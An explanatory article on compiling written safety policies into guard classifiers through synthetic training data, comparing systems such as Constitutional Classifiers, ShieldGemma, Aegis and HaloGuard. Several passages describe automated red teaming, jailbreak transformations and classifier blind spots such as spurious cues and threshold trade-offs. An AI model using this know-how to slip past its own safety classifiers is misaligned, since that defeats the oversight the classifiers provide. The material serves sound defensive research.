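# Compiling a written constitution into a fast classifier through synthetic training data

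## Written policies, safety classifiers and the route between them

A safety classifier is a second model, usually smaller than the language model it protects, that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI assistant and allows or blocks it. Developers generally have a document in ordinary language that lists what the assistant may and may not discuss. Some now train the classifier on a large number of example texts that a language model writes from this document. After training, the classifier works without the document. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, as a defence against people trying to extract weapons information. In July 2026, Astroware AI released freely downloadable classifiers on the same pattern, described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

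The document is called a constitution, and the checking model is called a guard classifier. An input classifier receives only the user's text, and an output classifier receives only the assistant's. Sharma and colleagues use one of each. Their output classifier scores the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through. The successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has an exchange classifier, which receives the assistant's text together with the conversation before it, because some harmful answers look harmless in isolation.

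For a concrete case, take an online pharmacy whose assistant answers customers' questions. Its constitution contains this rule:

> Block requests for a dose of a prescription medicine for a particular person. Allow general information printed in the patient leaflet.

Specifying the content a policy allows is as important as specifying the content it blocks. Sharma and colleagues keep a separate harmless constitution that lists content to allow, and they generate negative examples from it. Their chemical-weapons policy blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.

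A developer who trains a classifier from a page of written rules, rather than from messages people have marked acceptable or unacceptable, has a policy that people can read and argue about. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, pointed out that training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of judgements, and nobody can read that many and work out what they jointly require. Sharma and colleagues add that a developer can answer a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data. They also write that the constitution makes the classifier's intended behaviour open to inspection. The trained classifier may not behave as intended, however.

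### Two routes from policy to verdict

The obvious way to make a model follow a policy is to put the policy in its prompt. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives both the policy and the text to judge on every call. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They reason in writing about how the policy applies and then give a conclusion. If the pharmacy rewrites its rule, the classifier uses the new wording for the next message without being retrained.

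The other route uses the policy once, before the classifier is deployed. A language model, called the generator, uses the policy to write examples of texts that the policy allows and texts that it prohibits, and a smaller model is trained on them. This smaller model is called a compiled classifier. It takes less compute to run because it doesn't need to read the policy each time, but it must be retrained whenever the policy changes.

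Reading the policy does not guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's report on tests of the two models, the larger one scored 46.3% on a test with several policies in the prompt at once. An answer counts only if it matches the reference label under every policy, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform these models. A small trained classifier is therefore sometimes more accurate, and it also needs less compute. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs attention and a policy-reading model to review it.

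### What "compile" gets right and where it fails

The term "compiling" comes from programming. A compiler translates source code that people can read, once, into machine code that runs fast and no longer needs the source. Here the constitution corresponds to the source code and the trained classifier to the finished program. The analogy fits the timing, because the computationally heavy interpretation happens once, in advance. It also fits maintenance, because developers change the classifier's behaviour by editing the constitution and rebuilding the classifier.

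The compiler analogy fails because training a classifier doesn't guarantee that it preserves the policy's meaning. Engineers design compilers to preserve what the source code prescribes, and they treat any departure as a bug. A classifier learns whatever separates the blocked examples from the allowed ones in a finite sample of generated texts. OpenAI notes that an ordinary classifier trained on hand-labelled examples "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. The same is true when the examples are generated. If every blocked pharmacy example mentioned milligrams and no allowed example did, a classifier that blocked on "mg" would make no errors in training but would later block a customer who quoted the dose from a medicine's leaflet.

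*BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training guards from a policy definition and a few unlabelled examples, identifies two basic difficulties with purely synthetic data: diversity, since generated texts tend to vary less than real ones, and faithfulness, since labels from language models are often wrong. A software compiler has neither problem, because it translates every line of a program and does not infer a line's meaning from samples.

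Compilers also stop with an error message when they cannot parse source code, whereas a classifier returns a score for every message. If a customer writes that the leaflet gives the dose by body weight, that her son weighs 20 kilos, and that she would like the leaflet's figure for him, both halves of the pharmacy rule apply. The classifier's score for this message will depend on which examples the generator happened to write.

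Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* takes the compiler analogy further than any other work. Its pipeline has a component called the release compiler, and every harmful subcategory must have a paired counterfactual, a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent. A missing counterpart is a build error. These checks establish that the examples exist, but not that training on them produced the right behaviour. Establishing that requires measuring fidelity, which is how often the classifier's verdict matches that of careful readers applying the written policy.

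### The chain from text to verdict

For the pharmacy, the whole process runs as follows.

1. The developer writes the policy text, here the two-sentence rule.
2. The generator writes examples from it. The blocking half might yield "My mother is 81 and has weak kidneys, how much metformin should she take tonight?" and the allowing half "Does the metformin leaflet mention stomach upset?"
3. Each example gets a label, "block" or "allow". The developer can take it from the instruction under which the generator wrote the text, with no later judgement (a label by construction), or can have people or other models judge the finished text.
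4. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until examples labelled "block" tend to score high and the others low.
5. The developer chooses a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. A lower threshold stops more forbidden messages and also more innocent ones.
6. In operation the classifier scores each new message, and comparing the score with the threshold gives the verdict.

If the generator is told to write a forbidden request but produces a harmless question, a label based on the instruction will be wrong, and the classifier will learn the error. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's family of guards trained mainly on synthetic texts, uses human raters to label the texts because its generator is "not guaranteed to generate violative examples". *Fence* (2026), another pipeline, gives the generator a written definition of the guard's task and a few safe samples from the intended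 use. A second model then tries to tell the generated texts from real ones, and the generator receives its explanations as feedback. This makes the texts more realistic, but the second model does not check whether they break the rule.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 10,000 messages in a week, and careful readers would find 200 requests for a personal dose among them.

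| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Policy allows | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of allowed texts that the classifier blocks, here 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of forbidden texts that it lets through, 40 out of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of forbidden texts that it blocks, 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked texts that are forbidden, 160 out of 258, or 62%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.70 here.

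All of these hold for only one threshold. To judge the scores themselves, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range, plot precision against recall and report the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores at random gets roughly the share of forbidden texts in the sample, here 0.02.

The list omits accuracy because it barely separates a useful classifier from one that allows everything. The classifier in the table is right 98.6% of the time, and allowing everything would be right 98% of the time. Forbidden messages can be much rarer in real traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a million messages contain 400 forbidden ones. A classifier with the error rates in the table would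 catch 320 of them and block nearly 10,000 innocent messages, so its precision would drop from 62% to about 3%. Precision and F1 measured on a benchmark full of harmful prompts are therefore poor guides to performance on live traffic. The two error rates are better guides, provided the benchmark texts resemble the real ones.

Published figures are hard to compare for the same reason. The ShieldGemma team reports the area under the curve and the F1 at the best threshold, Astroware AI reports both error rates alongside F1, and Sharma and colleagues report how many more refusals their classifiers cause on Claude's actual traffic.

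### Where the method came from

Markov and colleagues built most of this route in 2022, relying mainly on human labour. They wrote a taxonomy of undesired content and detailed labelling instructions, annotators used these to label samples of real traffic, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. They filled gaps in the data with generated text. For self-harm, GPT-3 wrote posts from templates with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator and the type of text, and the team labelled the results.

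They also tried labelling synthetic texts according to the prompts that generated them. They produced twice as many of these texts as their labelled training set contained, and adding them made the classifier worse. They suspected that noisy labels were the cause, and noted that synthetic data had mostly helped projects with hardly any labelled data, while they had plenty. A developer with a new constitution and no data is in the same position as those earlier projects, so this result is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. The texts also came from GPT-3, which produced much worse writing than current models do.

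The word "constitution" comes from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. In their method, a model compares two answers to a harmful prompt and picks the better one according to one of roughly ten written principles. Those choices train a preference model, whose scores guide the assistant's training. The method therefore already used a written text to train a scoring model, but it did so to shape an assistant's conduct, whereas the constitutions behind guard classifiers govern only the classifier.

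*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes how to use a policy to steer a generator. A model first lists concepts that fall under the policy (credit card fraud, animal cruelty), then lists kinds of text and regions of the world, and finally writes prompts that combine them. The researchers wanted test questions for new applications, and judged 92.5% of a sample of 120 good enough for this. The ShieldGemma team later adopted the method to make training data.

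In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters as a safety classifier. An in-house red team, whose members specialise in attacking AI systems, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The researchers used three quarters of these for training and the rest for testing. Llama Guard receives a list of forbidden categories in its own prompt. To train it to use that list, the researchers removed the violated category from the list in some examples and changed the label to "safe". Llama Guard belongs partly to each route because it learned from labelled examples but also responds to changes in the written policy.

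### Five systems

Four of the five systems below come from Anthropic, Google and the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA has published two guard projects, *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) and *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). Several of the five systems draw on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection of conversations between crowdworkers and a language model.

| System | Who wrote the texts | Who set the labels | Which model the developer trained |
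|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues | A language model without safety training, working from the constitution; outside contractors supplied extra harmless texts | The generating instruction, harmful or harmless; another model filtered out refusals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (prototype), Claude 3.5 Haiku (later version) |
| *ShieldGemma* | Mostly Gemini, 120,000 texts; 14,000 more from HH-RLHF | Three human raters, by majority | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters |
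| Aegis 1.0, Ghosh and colleagues | Prompts from HH-RLHF; responses by Mistral | Twelve human annotators, at least three per item | Llama Guard (7 billion), NeMo43B (43 billion) |
| Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | Prompts from four existing collections; responses by Mistral-7B, refusals by Gemma-2-27B | Twelve human annotators for whole dialogues; a jury of three language models for responses in dialogues marked unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
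| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Language models working from the constitution, with real prompts as models of style | Construction, with automatic checks | Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters |

Only Constitutional Classifiers and HaloGuard generate their data from a constitution throughout. ShieldGemma uses synthetic texts with human labels, and it still receives the relevant principle in its prompt at run time. Aegis relies heavily on human annotation. Annotators made 86,736 judgements for its first version and agreed with one another about 74% of the time. People applying the same written policy often reach different verdicts, which is a concern for every system in the table.

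Even the two constitutional systems mix in outside material. Sharma and colleagues add the contractors' harmless texts to keep false positives down. Astroware AI uses prompts from public benchmarks as style models and as difficult negative examples. It takes these only from the benchmarks' training splits, but it also reports scores on several of the same benchmarks, including ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. HaloGuard has therefore been trained on some texts similar to those it is tested on.

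## Writing a policy that can generate training data

A policy for labelling finished texts can be short, because the people who apply it supply much of what it leaves out. Besides category definitions, Ghosh and colleagues gave the twelve annotators of NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset a regularly updated sheet of example questions, group training every two weeks or as needed, and corrections with explanations, and told them to go by tone and context. A generator has only the wording of its instruction and the tendencies left by its training, and it has to write a new text rather than judge an existing one.

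The word "violence" can label a text, but it is too vague to tell a model what to write. A model told to write about violence could produce a murder plan, an essay on the Battle of the Somme or a match report that says one team slaughtered another. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the same point about category lists: "A taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." A policy for generating training data has to describe the texts on both sides of the boundary in enough detail for a model to write examples of each.

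### The chemical-weapons constitution

Sharma and colleagues publish the constitution used for their later classifiers. The half on harmful content is brief and mainly covers conversations about Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled list in the international Chemical Weapons Convention, under four headings: acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery. A separate entry covers ways around export rules and suppliers' checks, and includes Schedule 2 chemicals as well. Two final entries cover access to chemical laboratories and the time and place of chemical research. The four headings follow the stages of a weapons project, so a generator that works through them writes requests about every stage, not just production.

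The harmless half is much longer and has three groups. These groups and the harmful half form a two-by-two grid, and the classifier should block only the harmful cell.

| | Chemistry | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | **Block:** the harmful constitution | **Allow:** building a homemade gun, creating a phishing scam, insider trading |
| Harmless | **Allow:** the chemistry of baking, batteries or soap; high-school lab procedures | **Allow:** gardening advice, a workout plan, explaining string theory |

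The top right cell is intentional, although it looks like a mistake. Sharma and colleagues did not train these classifiers to catch harm unrelated to chemical weapons, so a request for a phishing email passes and other safeguards have to deal with it. "Harmless" in a harmless constitution therefore means "outside this classifier's job". Without such examples, a classifier could do well in training by blocking anything that sounds criminal. The harmless chemistry examples similarly keep it from doing well by blocking anything that sounds like chemistry.

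Some lines in the harmless, non-chemical group reuse terms from the harmful list in another setting, such as "Increasing concentration when working", "Developing release systems for a computer program" and "Purification of natural gas". They are probably there to stop the classifier from treating words like "concentration" or "purification" as sufficient evidence of harm. One line in the harmless chemistry group allows very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, so whether text on that subject is permitted depends on its level of detail.

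The input classifier enforces some rules that aren't in the constitution. They appear in a fixed template that surrounds each message it judges. Under these rules, any attempt to teach the assistant a cipher or a new language counts as harmful, whatever the content, and so does a completely unintelligible dialogue. Someone who read only the constitution would wrongly expect the classifier to allow a customer to teach the assistant a children's code.

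### What the harmless half adds

To measure the effect of the harmless constitution, Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the data generated from it. They kept a fixed pool of ordinary benign texts, so the classifiers still had negative examples to learn from. They report that including the harmless-constitution data improved robustness to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) by "over 40%".

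Their text doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. If a system without the data stopped half of all attacks, a gain of 40 points would raise that share to 90%, while a relative gain of 40% would raise it to 70%. Even the relative gain would be large for data made up entirely of texts the classifier should allow.

Training on permitted examples can help a classifier catch more attacks. Developers block messages that score above a threshold, which they set so that few harmless messages get blocked. If the classifier gives high scores to questions about the chemistry of fireworks, the threshold has to be above those scores, and attacks with middling scores get through. Once the classifier has learned to give those questions low scores, developers can lower the threshold and catch those attacks. Sharma and colleagues give a similar explanation as the likely one,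 but did not test it separately.

They then removed the three harmless groups one at a time. Every removal reduced performance, more clearly for the output classifier than for the input classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. Removing the harmless non-chemistry group reduced performance even though the pool of ordinary benign texts remained. Each removal also left less training data, so part of the drop may come from having fewer examples, whatever their subject.

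The harmless chemistry group has about forty lines, most of them on household products, industry and school lessons. The resulting classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at equal robustness. The constitution may also contribute, since no line in it allows research-level organic synthesis. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding harmless categories to the constitution that an earlier classifier had blocked too often, then retraining.

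### HaloGuard's schema

Anthropic's published example covers one danger, while *HaloGuard 1.0* covers 29, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement. Its constitution has 46 files, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each of the 29 files on dangers contains a harmful part and a "harmless boundary" of permitted texts close to that policy. The other 17 files describe everyday subjects such as cooking, programming and news.

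Very little of this detail survives in the finished classifier, which chooses among 75 labels and finally returns safe or unsafe. The subcategories exist to direct the generator and to help the developer trace errors. An entry from the violence file, on choosing and using substances that make a fire spread, shows what the generator has to work with:

- a one-sentence description of the forbidden content
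- surface cues, the words that forbidden and permitted texts share, such as "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point"
- benign confusions, the permitted texts most easily mistaken for forbidden ones, here fire investigation reports, forensic detection of accelerants, campfire skills and fire science education
- coverage settings, with three kinds of request (direct, roleplay, hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which combine into 27 variants

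The surface cues and benign confusions systematically specify which permitted text the generator should write as the counterpart of each forbidden one, and which words to keep in both. Anthropic's line about concentration at work does this for a single case. Unlike the chemical, biological and nuclear files, the violence file also needs a section on figurative language ("kill it in the market").

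Each harmful policy also has one of four risk tiers, which determines how much related content is permitted and how Astroware AI mixes its data. Critical policies, such as those on chemical weapons and child sexual abuse material, permit only a narrow range of related content. High-risk policies, such as those on violence and hacking, permit a wider range, and moderate ones, such as those on drugs and fraud, permit a broad range. The sensitive tier covers subjects such as self-harm support and hate speech, where judgments depend on context and false positives are the main concern.

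### Shorter policies

*ShieldGemma* defines six types of harm in a sentence or two each. The definition of sexual content makes an exception for medical terms and sex education, and the definition of violence makes one for historical or educational context. The definitions of dangerous content and harassment list only what is forbidden, so they don't help a generator that has to write permitted texts about firearms.

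A language model supplied the missing detail by listing topics, subtopics and reasons why each might be harmful. The team did this for only four of the six types, leaving out violence and obscenity. Raters marked only 70 of the 4,500 test examples drawn from the resulting data as violence and 40 as obscenity. The classifier was supposed to learn all six types, but the team reports results only for the four it had generated data for.

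The prompt for the ShieldGemma models also shortens the full definition. The full definition of hate speech covers age, veteran status and gender identity, but the published training prompt lists eight characteristics and omits those three. If a rater uses the full definition to label an attack on old people as hate speech, the label doesn't match the instruction in the training example.

The first Aegis policy is closer to a constitution. Ghosh and colleagues wrote "Should not" and "Can" lists for most categories. For example, an assistant can explain how people manufacture controlled substances, but should not give step-by-step instructions. A generator needs a boundary described from both sides like this, although NVIDIA used the policy to fine-tune guard models on human labels.

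These policies differ on basic matters too. A bare obscene insult violates the profanity rules of both ShieldGemma and Aegis, but HaloGuard scores it near zero because it contains no harmful request. More detailed wording can clarify each policy's boundaries, but it won't make them match.

Aegis also has a class, "Needs Caution", for cases that the policy doesn't settle. Annotators chose it when they had too little context to call a text safe or unsafe, and they applied it to 148 of the 1,199 test items, about one in eight. NVIDIA then trained a defensive version of the guard to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a permissive version of the same guard to treat it as safe.

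The permissive guard had a higher F1 than the defensive guard on two outside test sets, scoring 0.77 against 0.68 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.68 against 0.64 on ToxicChat. The defensive guard scored higher on NVIDIA's own test set, 0.85 against 0.76. The areas under their precision-recall curves differed by at most 0.004 on all three sets. The two guards therefore ranked texts about equally well, and the reading of the ambiguous class mostly changed the threshold at which each called a text unsafe.

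In Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues kept the class for ambiguous cases. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Astroware AI has an equivalent. They label each example according to what it was generated to be, so even an ambiguous case gets a definite label when it is generated.

### Does finer text give a better boundary?

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives several reasons for dividing its policies so finely. A generator with a broad instruction tends to write the same few obvious examples, whereas thousands of narrow instructions make it cover the whole subject. Harmless counterparts are also easier to define for narrow cases. The counterpart to a harmful question about accelerants is a fire investigator's question about them, but a category as broad as "violence" has no obvious counterpart. Fine divisions also let a developer tune the data separately for each policy, find the subcategory where a classifier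 fails, and match the labels to another organisation's rules.

It also names three risks. Some subcategories may have too few examples, so Astroware AI sets target counts and repeats examples from thin ones. If its 1.26 million records were spread evenly, each subcategory would have about 430, including about 160 in English. The line may also fall in inconsistent places across neighbouring subcategories, which the benign confusions and risk tiers should limit. Finally, finer labels allow more labelling errors. The remedy for these errors is to train on a safe or unsafe verdict and have a model check the examples, but checking examples one at a time can't show that two subcategories contradict each other.

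The arguments are reasonable, but Astroware AI reports no experiment that isolates the effect of granularity. On average, its classifiers beat guards with 9 to 14 categories, though those guards also differ from HaloGuard in their base models, the amount and origin of their data, and their use of counterparts.

Aegis 2.0 comes closer to testing whether a more detailed taxonomy helps. Ghosh and colleagues added nine fine-grained categories to the list in their guard's prompt, and the guard became better at separating safe from unsafe texts. They take this as evidence for a more detailed taxonomy, but they attribute the improvement to phishing, malware and other risks in the test set that the core list lacked. By that explanation, the guard improved because the list covered more risks, not because it divided existing categories more finely.

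An earlier result, from the first Aegis project, points the other way. A 43-billion-parameter guard that received only the category names scored higher on all three test sets than the 7-billion-parameter defensive guard, which received the full "Should not" and "Can" text. On NVIDIA's own test set, the F1 scores were 0.89 and 0.85. The larger model's size may well explain the difference. Both Aegis comparisons also concern text in a guard's prompt, not text used to generate its training data.

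Testing directly whether more detail helps would be fairly simple. A developer could generate two datasets of equal size, one from HaloGuard's 46 file descriptions and one from its 2,940 subcategories, train the same model on each, and compare the fidelity of the two classifiers. Until then, the main argument for detail is that a developer must describe a counterpart before a generator can write it. Sharma and colleagues' ablations support describing the permitted side, but they do not show how finely to divide it.

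### The pharmacy rule, written out

In HaloGuard's format, the pharmacy's two-sentence rule on personal doses and leaflet information might have these harmful subcategories and permitted neighbours.

| Block | Shared words | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| A dose for the customer, given age, weight or illness | "how much", "mg", "my kidneys" | Why kidney disease affects dosing in general |
| A dose for a relative or friend | "my mother", "tablets", "tonight" | Whether a mother's tablets need to stay in the fridge |
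| Raising, lowering or stopping someone's dose | "double", "stop taking" | What the leaflet lists as effects of stopping suddenly |
| A personal dose presented as arithmetic | "per kilo", "calculate" | What "mg per kilo" means on a leaflet |

Following Anthropic's grid, the pharmacy would add harmful requests that fall outside the rule, such as help with forging a prescription, and ordinary questions about delivery times. It would label both as permitted for this classifier.

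The exercise soon turns up cases that the two sentences don't decide. For example, a customer writes that her dog weighs 12 kilos and asks how many of the vet's tablets to give. Read literally, the blocking half doesn't apply, because a dog is not a person. But a dose for this dog is not general leaflet information either.

A carer asks whether to give his father two metformin tablets tonight. The doctor prescribed one tablet twice a day, and his father missed this morning's. The carer is asking about an amount for a particular person, and the leaflet may well have general advice on missed doses.

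The generator will settle both cases if the pharmacy doesn't. Suppose it writes 2,000 requests for a personal dose, 40 of them about pets, and 2,000 permitted messages, none about pets. Because labels are assigned by construction, all 40 pet messages are labeled "block". The classifier can then learn to treat "my dog" as a reason to block on its own, and it may block a customer's question about whether the dog's tablets need refrigeration. Another generator might take "person" to exclude pets and mention them only in permitted questions about veterinary leaflets. A classifier trained on those examples could allow a request for a dog's dose. Both generators would be using the same policy, and the pharmacy would have chosen neither outcome.

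The carer's question has the same problem. If the generator mainly writes carers who ask for a forbidden dose, "my father" will appear mostly in blocked examples. The classifier will give little weight to the doctor having already set the dose unless some permitted examples include that detail.

*ShieldGemma* had a similar problem with topics chosen by a language model. Under the harm type "hate speech", the pipeline combined the topic "chef" with the subtopic "stereotype" and produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The definition covers characteristics such as race, religion and disability, but it does not name occupation. ShieldGemma's human raters could correct the label, but with labels by construction, the boundary of hate speech would have moved to include stereotypes about chefs.

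The pharmacy can close its two gaps with a few more sentences:

> Treat a dose for an animal like a dose for a person. Allow questions about how to follow a dose that a doctor or vet has already set, if the leaflet gives the same answer to every patient.

The new wording forbids the dog's dose and permits the missed tablet if the leaflet gives general advice on it. The generator can write examples of both. Some cases are still unclear. For example, a leaflet might give different advice on missed doses to patients over 75, and someone would have to decide whether that still counts as the same answer for every patient.

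No developer can foresee every such case, so it helps to look for gaps in the data as well as in the policy's wording. If a policy's permitted examples keep drifting into forbidden detail, *HaloGuard 1.0* treats this as a sign that the policy or its generation prompt is badly specified. In the first Aegis project, Ghosh and colleagues let annotators describe unlisted harms in their own words, which produced nine further categories. The pharmacy could check which subjects, such as pets or carers, occur on only one side of its generated data. It could also borrow "Needs Caution" as a third label and have the generator write undecided cases under it. The pharmacy would still have to choose a defensive or permissive reading of those cases before training, but it would have a record of the choice and could reverse it at the next retraining.

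## Generating examples from the policy

If the pharmacy asks a language model for 2,000 customer messages requesting a personal dose, many will probably be the same polite, well-punctuated question with a different medicine in it. Real customers leave out words, tell long stories and write in Hindi. A classifier trained on the generated messages could score well on similar generated messages but badly on real ones from the pharmacy's website. Developers therefore vary the instruction they give the model from one example to the next. They also try to make blocked and allowed examples differ only in what the policy forbids, because a classifier can learn from any other difference.

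### Queries, answers and transformations

Most AI assistants would refuse to write examples of what a chemical-weapons constitution classes as harmful, so Sharma and colleagues use a helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Their pipeline has four steps.

1. The helpful-only model writes queries across the categories of the constitution.
2. For each query, it writes harmful answers and harmless answers.
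3. Another language model, working from a prompt, removes refusals from the queries and answers.
4. Automatic transformations turn the remaining texts into further versions. They include translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the assistant), known jailbreaking techniques, and combinations of these.

The second step matters because the output classifier must judge only the answer. For a question about how much metformin a customer's mother should take, the generator could write one answer that specifies how many tablets to take and another that explains the leaflet's information on kidney disease. Both concern the same medicine and illness, but the pharmacy's rule forbids only the first.

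The refusal filter is needed because even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off topic. If refusals such as "I can't help with that" end up among the harmful answers, the classifier learns to treat them as harmful and may later block the assistant for refusing correctly. Sharma and colleagues list this filtering among the details a developer could easily miss.

The transformations multiply the data with little effort, since each new version keeps the label of its original. But the label is only reliable if the transformation preserves the meaning. A heavily altered request may no longer make sense to any model but would still be labeled "harmful". For the attacks in their test set, Sharma and colleagues checked this by comparing a model's answer to the altered prompt with its answer to the plain one, and discarded prompts whose answers overlapped too little.

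### Attacks written by a model

The prototype classifiers also learned from automated red teaming, in which one language model writes attacks on another. The attacking model receives descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and a forbidden query from the synthetic data. It outlines a conversation in stages, then writes out each stage, so an attack can run over many turns. Other models judge whether the target system gave a harmful answer.

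In many attacks that passed this test, the target's output looked harmful but did not answer the original question. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on all the attacks that passed, the classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts and did worse on automated evaluations. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers sufficiently matched a helpful-only model's answer to the original question when asked directly.

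Since this procedure produces only harmful examples, they added a nearly equal number of harmless conversations on the same dangerous subjects, such as ones asking what sarin gas is or whether international law bans chemical weapons. Attacks and harmless conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

Sharma and colleagues found that this data improved the prototype, but they left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. In preliminary experiments, the harmless conversations were too similar to the harmful categories in the constitution and made the training data noisier. This could happen if a generated conversation starts with "What is sarin gas?", which is basic enough to be permitted, and then moves on to keeping the agent stable in storage, which the constitution forbids. The conversation would still be labeled "harmless".

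### A grid of topics, uses and places

Google's *ShieldGemma* varies its examples by combining a harm type with a topic, a subtopic, a use case (an email, a tweet, a list of frequently asked questions) and a locale. This method follows one that Radharapu and colleagues devised for test questions. The request for a report on hot-headed head chefs came from the combination "hate speech, chef, stereotype, report, UK".

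The team used this grid to generate 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs, all in English and spread evenly over harm types, topics and use cases. A second model wrote each response, given the prompt, the policy and an instruction to produce either a harmful or a harmless answer.

A grid determines what the developer asks for, but the generator's output may be less evenly distributed. Radharapu and colleagues counted keywords in 3,269 prompts generated from their grid. Five regions made up 53.4% of region mentions, and five concepts, including fraud and cockfighting, made up 31.6% of harmful-activity mentions. Five percent of the prompts used a how-to guide format, while 13 other formats appeared once each.

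Keyword counts miss many matches. For example, a prompt beginning "Write a poem" does not match the keyword "poems". When the researchers read 120 of the prompts, they found the intended concept in 99.2% and the intended region in 96.7%. The generator had some freedom to choose a format and region that suited each concept, which may explain part of the imbalance. A developer who needs even coverage should therefore count the finished texts as well as the instructions.

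The ShieldGemma team then used two models to expand the data. The first, a critic, reads a batch of examples and suggests how to make them more varied in meaning and sentence structure, and the second writes a new example that follows the suggestion. This produced 10,000 texts, and the same procedure aimed at harder examples produced 10,000 more. The team also added 14,000 HH-RLHF conversations, bringing the total to 134,000. It kept only the first message of half of these conversations and the first exchange of the other half.

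### Choosing 15,000 texts to label

Human raters label ShieldGemma's texts, and each text costs money to label, so the team kept only 15,000, about one in nine. It chose them with cluster-margin sampling, a four-step method meant to avoid near-duplicates and texts that a model already classifies correctly. Raters would have spent much of their time on such texts if the sample had been random.

1. BERT, an older and fairly small language model, converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
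2. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings. Agglomerative clustering, for example, starts with every text on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups.
3. Gemma 1, an earlier model in the family that ShieldGemma builds on, estimates the probability *p* that each text violates any of the policies. The margin is |*p* − 0.5|, and the *k* texts with the smallest margins become candidates.
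4. The algorithm goes round the clusters, taking candidates from each in turn, until it has enough.

The margin usually means the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With two classes, that gap is |*p* − (1 − *p*)| = 2|*p* − 0.5|, so ShieldGemma's version ranks the texts in the same order. *Is margin all you need?* (2022), a comparison of methods for choosing which data to label, describes the original algorithm in more detail. The algorithm clusters the data only once, no matter how many batches follow, and fills each batch from the smallest clusters first.

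Suppose the pharmacy has ten generated messages, chooses six candidates and can afford to label three.

| Cluster | Estimated probability of a violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dose for a relative | 0.48, 0.55, 0.44, 0.61, 0.97 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.11, 0.47 |
| Missed tablets | 0.52, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.20 |
| Dose for a pet | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Delivery times | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.48, 0.47 |

The six messages with the smallest margins are four about relatives, one about missed tablets and the one about a pet. Choosing only the three with the smallest margins would give the raters two messages about relatives and one about missed tablets. Taking one message from each cluster in turn gives them one about relatives, one about missed tablets and the one about a pet.

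The method depends on the first model giving the right texts probabilities near 0.5. If Gemma 1 had given the pet message a probability of 0.03, the message would have had a margin of 0.47 and would not have become a candidate. ShieldGemma therefore kept 10% of the high-margin examples, in case some of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong.

The team used 10,500 of the selected texts for training, to match the amount used to train Llama Guard, and 4,500 for testing. The test set therefore also over-represents texts that were difficult for Gemma 1, so scores on it are a poor guide to performance on everyday messages.

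### Identity swaps and images

After labelling, *ShieldGemma* expands the training data again to keep the classifier from associating particular groups with harm. A language model finds identity terms, such as "Japanese" or "male", and the pipeline picks another term at random from the same category. A model then rewrites the text with the new term, keeping the meaning and correcting the grammar. People check the results and remove bad ones. The new text takes the label of the original, so an insult labelled as hate speech keeps that label when the nationality it targets changes.

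Changing the group named in an example can make its label wrong. A stereotype about one nationality may mean nothing when applied to another, and a true statement about one religion's history may be false of another's. Human reviewers have to catch these cases.

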